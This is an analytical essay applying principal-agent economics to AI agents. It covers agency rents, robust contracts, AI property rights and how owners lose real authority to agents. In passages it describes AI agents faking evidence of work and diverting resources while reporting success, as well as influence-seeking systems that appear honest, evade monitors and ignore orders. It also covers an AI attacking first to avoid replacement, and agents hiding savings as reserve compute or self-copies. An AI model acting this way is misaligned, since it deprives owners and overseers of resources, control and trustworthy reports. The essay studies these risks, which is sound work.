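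Christiano wrote that most researchers would model a more intelligent agent as one with more information, which causes agency problems in the usual way. Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information do so, such as what the agent knows about its own ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of it. He was right that greater intelligence need not raise rents. But an agent that can convincingly fake evidence of work has more private information about its effort, which is the kind of information that raises rents in the model.

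Better tests favour the owner. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies users who pay a provider for a task and cannot see which language model the provider ran. The provider's gain fell steadily as the user's set of available tests grew, except in some cases where testing made it worthwhile for the user to pay for the most expensive model. Both sides could then gain.

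Hanson continued to emphasize inspection in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), which considers an AI whose goals change radically as its abilities grow. He thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor a very profitable system would fail to notice the change. He may well be right about a company that depends on one system, but the table suggests that he needs to be right by a good margin, because the rent grows faster and faster as the two probabilities approach each other.

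### How well the existing models fit AI

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the literature to check whether it supports Hanson. They searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers. Economists have had little reason to write such models. When they study mistakes, they usually assume the agent makes them, for instance a customer or worker dealing with a more sophisticated firm.

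The models in Hanson's argument therefore pair perfectly rational agents with perfectly rational principals. The owner in the example compared 12 with 16 and chose not to pay for work. An owner who always makes such comparisons correctly, and who can decline to delegate, cannot on average do worse with an agent than without one, so no model built this way could have produced the outcome that Hanson wanted his opponents to find in the literature.

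Hanson replied to Christiano that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents existed and did not show huge added rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to a search for "principal agent", and later to a narrower search and three papers. The reader said the papers either had a perfectly rational principal or limited the principal and the agent equally. Hanson may have had other papers in mind, but nobody in the exchange identified a model of the kind he described.

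Results in this field are also sensitive to their assumptions, which Carlier and Davidson gave as a reason not to expect a general answer about the size of AI rents. An example from Dütting and colleagues shows how sensitive they are. An agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a large effort at a cost of 2. Doing nothing produces nothing. Either effort produces an outcome worth 1 or 7 to the owner, and the chance that it is worth 7 is one half with moderate effort and five sixths with large effort. The owner's best contract pays the agent 3 if the outcome is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then makes the large effort, and the owner keeps 3.5 on average.

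At that payment, however, the agent gains exactly as much from moderate effort as from large effort. If large effort actually costs it 2.01, it switches to moderate effort, and the owner's average profit falls to 2.5. An error of half a percent in her estimate of the agent's cost therefore reduces her profit by more than a quarter. She could protect herself by paying 3.1, which would leave her about 3.42, but she would do this only if she suspected that her estimate was slightly wrong.

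Almost all the models that Carlier and Davidson considered also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which matters directly for accidents with AI. They described to the economist Daniel Garrett a hypothetical principal who rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking only of carbon capture. If the AI finds a chemical reaction that reduces carbon dioxide but kills everyone, she has given it an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such perverse outcomes cannot happen.

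Hanson replied that his claim was about who has to make the argument, and denied having said that the literature was strong evidence against large rents. He had seen thousands of critiques saying that economic theory rests on unproven assumptions, and thought one could say the same of theories in any field. He argued that human principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so if models that leave this out missed much of real agency problems, economists would have plenty of reason to write better ones. He also rejected the idea that a model teaches nothing when its conclusion follows quickly, and gave supply and demand as a counterexample.

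The last of these seems right, and Carlier and Davidson partly agreed, since they wanted new models to estimate the rents of AI agents. The complaint about generic criticism is weaker. A theory can leave out many things and still be useful, but the disagreement with Christiano is about what happens as agents become more capable than their owners. The standard models assume no such gap in capability, so they provide no evidence for or against its effects.

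### Owners who do not know what the agent can do

One branch of the theory drops the assumption that the owner knows every action the agent could take, and it supports Hanson better than the papers he pointed to. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst outcome it could give her. Her best contract pays the agent a fixed share of output.

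Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* illustrates the reasoning with numbers. The owner knows that the agent has an action that produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10. She offers it a third of output, so it would gain 20 from the known action, which is 30 in pay minus the cost of 10. If it chooses an action she has never thought of, it must expect to gain at least 20 from that action too. Its expected pay is then at least 20, and she can expect at least 40 because her share of output is twice the agent's.

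If the agent takes the known action, she gets 60, so her ignorance costs her 20 at most. A third is also the best share to offer here. With a share α, her guarantee is

(1 − α) × 90 − 10 × (1 − α)/α

which is largest when α equals the square root of 10/90. She may do better still by choosing the share at random, and *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

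*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains the result by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. This claim holds only if the agent benefits through its share of output. Carroll assumes that no action has a negative cost to the agent, so no action can be attractive in itself. If the claim held for AI agents, owners could safely employ systems whose abilities they did not understand.

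This assumption fails if the agent can divert the owner's resources. Suppose an unknown use of the owner's computers is worth *b* to the agent, apart from any pay. The agent now needs only 20 − *b* from its third of the output, so the owner's guarantee falls from 40 to 40 − 2*b*. If the diversion is worth 20 or more to the agent, she has no guarantee. She also has no guarantee if the agent can make output look larger than it is, because its pay no longer depends on what she receives.

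Carroll also assumes that output never falls below zero. Suppose an unknown action costs the agent nothing and produces 100 nine times out of ten, but loses 1,000 otherwise. The agent gets a third of the 100 and, with limited liability, pays nothing towards the loss. It expects 30, which is better than 20, so it takes the gamble. The owner thought she was guaranteed a gain of 40, but she now expects a loss of 40 (0.9 × 66.7 − 0.1 × 1,000). Garrett's chemical reaction is an extreme version of this case.

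*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) also considers what the owner learns over time. She sees what the agent did in each period, and so can discover actions she did not know about. How much this helps depends on whether she thinks the set of possible actions stays the same, grows, or changes independently from one period to the next. Assuming that the set stays the same would be risky for AI agents that developers replace with more capable versions every few months.

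### Who enforces the contract

In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with historical cases. Richard III was the protector of Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents under strong institutions that punish them if they go too far. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain AI systems, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

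A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected cases that suited his argument. Ministers and generals have also deposed many adult rulers, so the useful comparison is whether child rulers lost their thrones to advisers more often than adults did. Nobody in the discussion had the figures. Another commenter thought Hanson had addressed the average agent, when the danger is that at least one powerful agent turns against its principal. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

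Hanson agreed that history has many agency failures, some by smart agents, but said that a few examples do not show that the problem is worse on average with smarter agents. He conceded that the models usually leave out norms and laws. He added that lawyers, sociologists and political scientists use the same literature, and that plenty of it does not assume enforceable contracts.

The hidden-action model can accommodate part of Armstrong's point. Suppose the agent still collects the payment for success after half of its failures. In the example where shirking succeeds 40% of the time, the owner must then promise 50 instead of 25, and the rent rises from 10 to 35. If the agent can always collect, no promised payment gives it a reason to work. Enforcement therefore affects what an agent can take well before an AI could depose anyone.

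Some readers thought that Armstrong was taking the word "contract" too literally. People give tasks to software by designing it, and one commenter argued that the "contract" with an AI is its system of motives, which the AI would itself want to preserve, so nobody would have to enforce it in court. Carlier and Davidson replied that motives and enforcement both matter but should be kept separate, because an agent's motives are its goals in the model, while enforcement is a background condition.

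The reply about motives removes the need for a court, but it makes the content of the contract more important. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a language model's reward function, the rule that scores its outputs in training, as that contract. Like Hadfield and Koh, it stresses that the contract is incomplete. An AI that faithfully followed incomplete instructions and resisted changes to them would be a worse agent than one whose contract a court could refuse to uphold.

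Carlier and Davidson also expected the enforcement problem to limit itself, because people would quickly notice that they could not hold AI systems to their terms and would stop using them. This is plausible if a system openly refuses to work, but much less so if it diverts a small amount of resources and reports good results, because its owner would see no sign of failure.

### Models with weaker owners since 2020

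Several later models do give the principal human limitations. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) simulates the hidden-action problem when the principal and the agent both lack some of the information that the standard theory gives them. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) models a principal who rationally ignores some of what she could know about her agents because paying attention takes effort. She is closer to an investor with a company full of AI agents, though being unable to watch everything is a milder handicap than misunderstanding what one sees.

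In other work, the principal learns by trial and error. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chose between two language models of different sizes and decided how much effort to spend on mathematics problems. The principal, a learning program, tried 21 possible shares of the reward over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical best. But the agent had finished training and did not change during the test, so it could not mislead the principal in early rounds to get better terms later, as a more capable agent might try to do.

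Simple contracts are also easier to learn, according to results that Dütting and colleagues survey. A principal who has to discover the best fixed share over *S* rounds loses a total on the order of *S*^(2/3) compared with the ideal. If she sets a separate payment for each of *m* outcomes, her total loss in the worst case is at least on the order of *S*^(1 − 1/(*m*+2)). With a million rounds, ten outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, she loses about 0.01 a round with the fixed share and 0.32 with separate payments. An owner who understands her agents poorly may therefore have to give up the fine-tuned contracts that keep rents low in theory.

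*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which cites cooperation between humans and AI as a motive, still follows the older pattern. In its model, the principal knows how the world behaves and the agent is mistaken about it. Hanson asked for concrete models in which a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems. The models with inattentive or learning principals are a start, but they do not yet include an agent that understands its owner's business better than she does and uses that knowledge against her.

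## The case that AI agents build up wealth and influence of their own

In the example of the investor's $100 million fund, agents that took only 1% a year ended up with more than half of the wealth because they saved what they took. Hanson did not address this possibility in his argument about rents because he read Christiano as predicting very large rents. Christiano's March 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, describes two ways people might gradually lose control of the world. Only the second involves AI systems that gather resources for themselves.

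### Christiano's two-part scenario

The first part depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to get better at persuading people much faster than at giving them good advice. For the same reason, he thought it would be better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

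People would use these systems anyway and judge them by measures that roughly track what they want. At first they could correct a measure that went wrong. Later, a police force run to minimise complaints might suppress them and hide its failures, and companies might make more of their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Eventually people would find the corrections too complicated to work out and would leave them to AI systems with measurable goals of their own. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

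The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own reasons would also score well, because systems get used when they do their job well. Christiano thought such systems might be common, since influence is useful for a great many goals besides the one the developers intended. But he also noted that training makes small changes to systems that already work, so it might produce roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely but still possible that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

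Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, a system can gain influence by seeming honest. Monitoring helps only as long as the monitors understand more than the systems they watch, and automated monitors might seek influence too. For years the systems would mostly make money for their owners and give sensible advice, with an occasional disaster such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack might start such a breakdown. People might also lose control without violence, if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

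### Ordinary rents, kept and reinvested

Christiano has since explained that he does not expect unusually large rents. He thinks AI systems would become rich from ordinary rents rather than from great ability alone. He compared the arrival of AI to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Humans would likewise be in danger when they had to fight AI systems enriched by years of rents, or compete with them for scarce resources.

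Principal-agent models cannot show this harm because they end when the job is done. If a worker saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, none of the employer's loss is rent, so the models do not count it.

Hanson was closer to this view than his argument with Christiano suggests. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he described a well-known concern that AI systems might save their pay and eventually control most capital, but set it aside because he thought Christiano feared something else. After Christiano's clarification, their main difference is whether the AI systems' income comes from pay or from rents.

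### Could people simply do the same?

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the reply that if AI systems can grow rich by saving, so can people. Suppose that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much, and humans keep 99%.

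The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly rich group of humans has an equivalent one. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could make a harmless move and then use that strategy herself. Christiano added that humans need influence they can put to any use, because they don't yet know what they will want in the distant future.

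He thought the assumption was a reasonable starting point but listed ways it could fail, several of which come from the difference between simple and complicated goals. It may be easier to build an AI or an institution that maximises something countable than one that serves what its owner would want on reflection. Systems with one simple goal may also cooperate more easily with one another. Owners with faithful AI could still fall behind if they insisted on approving every step, because they would reject good strategies they did not understand.

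Human values also last only as long as people hold them, and people need food and clean air to survive and can be manipulated. An AI system with a fixed goal can preserve that goal by storing a copy of itself and waiting.

Threats are another problem for the argument from symmetry, which works only if one side's loss is always the other side's gain. Suppose the AI systems with 1% of the world's resources can credibly threaten a conflict that has a 40% chance of destroying everything. Their expected loss would be 0.4% of the world's resources, while humans' would be 39.6%. Humans might reasonably hand over anything less than 39.6% to avoid the conflict. A group of humans with 1% could make the same threat, but few people would be willing to carry it out.

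The most ordinary reason the assumption could fail is that people like to spend money. An AI system whose goals concern only the distant future can invest everything it has. Humans could do the same, but they would have to give up most of what they want wealth for.

### A model with two stocks of wealth

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, of how rents and saving interact. Let *W* be the owners' wealth, *V* the agents' wealth and *r* the return that both earn. In each period a fraction ℓ of the owners' income leaks to the agents. The owners save a fraction *s* of what remains, and the agents reinvest everything. Then

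*W*(*t*+1) = [1 + *s*(1 − ℓ)*r*] × *W*(*t*)

*V*(*t*+1) = (1 + *r*) × *V*(*t*) + ℓ*r* × *W*(*t*)

The agents start with nothing and save everything they earn. If the return is 10% a period and 2% of the owners' income leaks to the agents, the agents take 0.2% of the owners' wealth each period. When the owners also save everything, their wealth grows by 9.8% a period, close to the 10% the agents earn on theirs, and the agents hold half of all wealth only after about 381 periods. When the owners save half, their wealth grows by 4.9% a period, and the agents hold half of all wealth after about 69 periods, by which time the owners have 27 times their starting wealth.

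The table gives the number of periods until agents hold half of all wealth.

| Leak, as a share of owners' income | Owners save everything | Owners save 90% | Owners save half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 762 | 249 | 84 |
| 2% | 381 | 179 | 69 |
| 4% | 190 | 119 | 54 |

The difference between the saving rates of owners and agents matters more than the size of the leak. If owners save half, doubling the leak from 2% to 4% brings the halfway point forward by only 15 periods. Cutting it a hundredfold, to 0.02%, delays the halfway point to period 168. That is still less than half of the 381 periods it takes when owners save everything and lose 2%. The leak gives the agents their first capital, and most of the rest comes from compound growth. If the agents also spent half of what they received, they would need about 727 periods.

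Better auditing of each transaction therefore gives owners less extra time than one might expect. Finding the agents' savings works much better. If owners save half of their income, lose 2% of it to the agents, and recover a tenth of the agents' holdings each period, the agents' share of all wealth levels off at about 3%. If the agents cannot carry anything from one period to the next, they never accumulate wealth, however long the losses continue.

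The model assumes that the agents earn the same return as the owners. If they earned less, because they had to hide their money or could not use banks, the process would be slower and might stop. Competition between copies of an AI could also leave each one with just enough to pay for its computing.

### What an AI system can keep under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write that AI systems cannot legally own anything under present American law. An AI system, like other software, belongs to whoever creates it. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and has a right to all the money it makes. Nobody legally has to keep a promise made to an AI. A customer who has agreed to pay it can refuse, its owner can take any payment it receives, and an owner who has offered it a share of the proceeds can change her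 mind.

Idaho and Utah have statutes that deny legal personhood to AI. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, proposed a law confirming that AI cannot be considered a person in Kentucky (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James, 2026). The law would also keep people criminally responsible for conduct they carry out using AI (*Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, Buczek, 2026).

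A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that companies could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill follows a model law, written by three advocacy groups, that treats chatbots as products and not as people. Its sponsors introduced it on October 5, 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November. The bill is mainly about harm to users, but it would also put chatbots in a category of things that have no right to a bank account.

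Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect the same pattern in practice, with most agents being assets that an owner starts, powers, maintains and eventually retires. They think agents built to survive on their own resources are unlikely to predominate, because such agents are risky and not very useful. This is a sensible forecast of what people will build on purpose, but it doesn't cover Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which look useful and arise without anyone intending them.

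An agent can still control assets it does not legally own. Software that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, can move the money regardless of whose it is. An agent could also save in forms that need no legal title, such as spare computing capacity labelled as a reserve, copies of itself on other machines, or influence over people who have come to depend on its advice. But an owner who discovers any of this is entitled to take it back or shut it down. In the two-stock model, present law therefore makes the savings easy to recover, but only after the owner has found them.

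### Hanson's comparison with slaves

Hanson compared AI systems with slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. He argued that most of the wealth AI creates could likewise go to the AI's owners, and agents would keep only their rents. Christiano agreed that AI systems would get rich only through rents.

Agents can still overtake owners when most of the gains go to owners. In the two-stock model, owners who receive 98% of the income from their capital and spend half of it hold only half of all wealth after 69 periods. The outcome depends on whether the agents can save the other 2%. Some slaves were able to save under Roman law, which allowed a slave to manage a fund called the *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the master, but some slaves used theirs to buy their freedom.

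The comparison with slavery is imperfect, and the differences support both sides of the argument. Slaves wanted freedom whatever their owners did, whereas developers have at least some influence over what an AI system pursues. But slave owners had the support of courts and armed men who were as capable as the slaves, while owners of AI may need AI systems to do their auditing and policing.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems property

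Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can, because they think this would make a violent conflict less likely. Most people who worry about AI systems having their own money would instead conclude that the law should keep denying it to them.

Salib and Goldstein start with what happens without such rights. An AI company has a strong reason to replace a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% if it can get one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, and once it is capable enough, it has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players, each of whom can attack the other or leave it alone. In each cell of the table, the first payoff is for humans and the second is for AI systems.

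| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think several possible solutions would fail. Punishment would do little to deter AI systems that already expect to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would harm humans as much as it benefited the AI, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

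Small contracts avoid this last problem. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it likes, and an ordinary court could handle a failure to deliver by either side. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has received 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Both sides then do better by continuing to trade, as long as each expects the other to do so. The AI needs property rights because it has no reason to trade for something its owner can immediately take away.

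Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, the two sides had roughly similar abilities.

### How much patience and trust the model needs

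The figure of 1,667 exchanges is correct only if players value later gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only for very patient players. If a player values each exchange at δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A less patient player would prefer to attack a peaceful opponent, however long the trading might last. For trade to be the better choice at a discount rate of 5% a year, its yearly gains have to be worth about 5% of what a successful attack would bring, which seems achievable while humans have a lot to offer.

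Trust is a further requirement. Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. If long-run trade is worth *T* to each side, a player should cooperate only if the chance that the other side will cooperate is above

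1,000 / (*T* − 4,000)

After 1,667 exchanges *T*, the value of trade, is 5,001, and the player has to be 99.9% sure that the other side will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50% after 2,000 exchanges, and to 17% if trade is eventually worth 10,000. Rights alone may therefore not be enough in the early years, when neither side knows how long the trading will continue.

### What humans would have to sell

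The gains from trade also depend on humans having something that AI systems want. Humans could sell resources, but only until they had sold those that the AI systems valued more than humans did. After that, they would have to sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is valuable enough. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off hiring an accountant who takes twice as long and charges $300, because doing the taxes herself would mean giving up $500 of legal work.

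Comparative advantage ensures that some trade is worthwhile, but not that it pays humans enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein admit that their argument fails if AI systems are short of something people need to survive, such as energy, because keeping humans alive would then cost more than their work was worth. They think a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which is possible but risky to rely on.

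### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

One objection is that AI systems with property could use it to become strong enough to defeat humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for systems that humans can easily control, or for those powerful enough to win with almost no losses. In their model, systems between these extremes would attack anyway if they had no rights, so granting rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. Salib and Goldstein concede that delay would be harmful if the system used the time to become unbeatable.

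To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems might have to keep records of how they use computing power and get human approval before improving themselves, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation helped the system gain, since the violation might cause no immediate damage. Humans could also prepare to destroy the world's capacity to make advanced AI chips, a loss that would hurt AI systems more than people. All of these measures require humans to detect what an AI is doing with its money, which would at least be easier with legal accounts than with hidden ones.

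Salib and Goldstein's model counts humans as a single player, so it misses a further loss to capital owners. Rights would turn part of the owners' income into the agents' income. Suppose agents in the two-stock model openly earned 20% of the income from owners' capital, the owners saved half of the rest and the return stayed at 10%. The agents would then hold half of all wealth after about 25 periods instead of 69. Trade might make the owners richer in absolute terms, as Salib and Goldstein expect, but it would also make the agents' share of wealth grow faster.

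Even if humans and AI systems stayed at peace, their shares of resources could change as AI systems grew wealthier. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If growing wealth raised the AI systems' chance of winning to 90%, they would expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. AI systems would then accept a peaceful division only if it gave them at least 72%.

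In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject AI personhood altogether as unjustified and disastrous. They argue partly that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious AI might not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood. Salib and Goldstein's argument is unaffected by this point because it depends only on whether AI systems respond to incentives, but Hoel and Aguirre's other concerns, including loss of control and "machine corporations", are relevant to it. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons stay in control.

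Denying rights to AI systems would not be enough to stop them from building up wealth and influence. A corporation can already own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, so an AI system that makes all of a corporation's decisions can in practice use those rights without holding them itself.

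## The case that owners keep legal title but lose the decisions

An AI system that made every decision at the investor's company would have most of the advantages of owning it, even though she still held the shares. Economists have studied the same separation between people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may defer to the top executives, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. People at each level have the right to refuse, but they usually don't know enough to want to use it.

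### How an owner loses control without giving up any rights

In the model, an owner hires an agent to find a project. The possible projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The owner and the agent each put effort into learning what every project is worth. The owner succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the owner succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the agent succeeds, she accepts its recommendation, and if neither does, no project is chosen.

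The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the owner is informed 10% of the time (*E* = 0.1) and the agent 90% (*e* = 0.9), the agent's choice prevails in 81% of cases, even though the owner could legally overrule it every time. The owner chooses in 10% of cases, and in the other 9% neither is informed and nothing happens.

Whether she should mind depends on how closely their preferences agree. Let *B* be the profit from her favourite project, and α the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from the agent's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence of their preferences. Before the cost of her effort, she expects

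[*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α] × *B*

If her favourite project is worth $10 million, she expects the following.

| Congruence (α) | How often the agent's choice prevails | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | $9.1m |
| 0.8 | 81% | $7.5m |
| 0.4 | 81% | $4.2m |
| 0.1 | 81% | $1.8m |

She has equally little control in every row, but in the top row this costs her nothing. Accepting the agent's proposals makes sense as long as α is above zero. If α were −0.2 and she knew it, she would reject every proposal she did not understand and expect $1 million. If she wrongly believed that α was positive, she would keep approving them and lose $0.6 million on average. An owner therefore needs a fair idea of what the agent prefers, though she does not need to understand the projects.

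A better-informed agent also gives her less reason to investigate for herself. Her gain from being informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as *e* rises. Suppose α is 0.8 and being informed with probability *E* costs her $10 million × *E*². Taking the agent's knowledge as given, her best choices are as follows:

| | Agent informed 50% of the time | Agent informed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Owner informed | 30% | 14% |
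| Agent's choice prevails | 35% | 77% |
| Owner's profit after the cost of her effort | $4.9m | $7.4m |

With the better agent, the owner earns 50% more and makes fewer than half as many decisions. Nobody has deceived her, and she would be foolish to switch back.

The agent may also prefer that the owner stay ignorant. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent with early information that would make the owner's investigation easier. The agent gains by sharing it only if β, the fraction of its own benefit that it gets from the owner's favourite project, is greater than *e*, the probability that the agent is informed about the projects. An agent that is informed half the time will share if it gets more than half of its benefit when the owner decides, but one that is informed 90% of the time needs more than 90%. A very capable agent can thus have a reason to withhold information from its owner even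 when the two want similar things.

### Why AI agents would probably have more real authority than employees

Several conditions increase a subordinate's real authority, and most of them will be stronger with AI. One is overload. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, as happened at the headquarters of the large conglomerates formed in the 1960s. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should even take on more subordinates than it can comfortably supervise, because people who expect their boss to overrule them stop looking for good projects. This reason for leaving agents alone may not apply to AI. Hadfield and Koh point out that most humans dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's reward so that it does not shirk. An owner with enough time could then supervise AI agents closely without discouraging them. But a company can copy its agents in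 minutes, so it can easily have more of them than she has time to supervise.

Urgency works in the same direction. Suppose the owner starts with a 10% chance per day of working out what a proposal is worth, and the opportunity lasts *T* days. Ignoring interest, she does best to approve it without any check if

α/(1 − α) ≥ 0.1 × *T*

For an opportunity that lasts 30 days, she should do so only if α is at least 0.75. For one that lasts five days, the threshold falls to one third. If AI agents trade in markets where opportunities last an hour, the threshold is about 0.004, so she should approve almost anything that is not harmful on average.

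In the example, dispersed ownership makes little difference. If 100 equal shareholders owned the company and the agent were informed 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of them was informed would fall only from 14% to 12%, because a little attention takes each of them almost no effort. In practice, though, nobody can understand a complicated company with a little attention. If it took a week of study to learn anything useful, few small shareholders would bother.

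Paying the agent a share of the profit increases the agent's real authority instead of restoring the owner's control, because it makes the agent search harder and the owner check less. If the share is large enough, though, the agent recommends the owner's favourite project every time, and she no longer needs control.

Owners can also let an agent act and keep the right to reverse its decision afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and note that an owner who has to pay to reverse a decision will do so only when the decision is costing her more than the reversal would. If replacing the AI agents would stop the investor's company for a month and cost $3 million, she will put up with any loss smaller than $3 million. That figure is likely to rise once the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

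### What the instructions leave out

The right to decide matters because nobody can settle everything in advance. Aghion and Tirole assume that the parties cannot describe the projects when they sign the contract, so the contract can only state who will choose among them. Economists call such a contract incomplete because it does not specify what should happen in every situation. The investor's instruction to make the company grow is an extreme case, since it does not cover whether the agents may buy a competitor, lobby a regulator or borrow against the data centre.

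*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, as Hadfield and Koh do, because designers cannot get the reward right in every situation. Contracts between people also have gaps, but law and custom help to fill them. A driver told to cut delivery costs knows that he may not throw the parcels in a river, although his contract does not mention rivers. A system that learns only from its reward does not know this. The paper therefore proposes research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it, as people do.

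By 2025 the problem had become harder to locate. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers now build an agent. They train a model to predict text, adjust it using human ratings or written principles, and then add filters and instructions that users generally cannot see. No single stage contains the whole "contract", and changes at one stage can have unintended effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and its later response to a user having trouble with their spouse included a suggestion to hire an assassin.

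Hadfield and Koh ask when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should defer to a human. For capital owners, the answer does much to determine who is in charge. Asking about every gap makes an agent slow and exhausting to own, but if it never asks, it has real authority over everything the investor forgot to mention.

### An agent with several principals

The investor is only one of the agent's principals. A developer trained it, the company that deploys it may have trained it further and given it standing instructions, and an employee or customer gives it specific tasks. These principals can disagree, and unless the developer has settled whose wishes take priority, the agent must decide. Aghion and Tirole find that divided authority can help or hurt an agent. Principals who distrust one another may examine its proposals more closely, but the agent may also be able to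 play them off against each other.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit made a related distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of the other people it affects. An investor can lose out under either kind of alignment. A directly aligned agent operated by a company's chief executive may help the executive hide a bad year from the investor. A socially aligned agent may turn down a profitable factory because it would poison a river. Many people would want the agent to do this, even though it takes the decision away from the investor.

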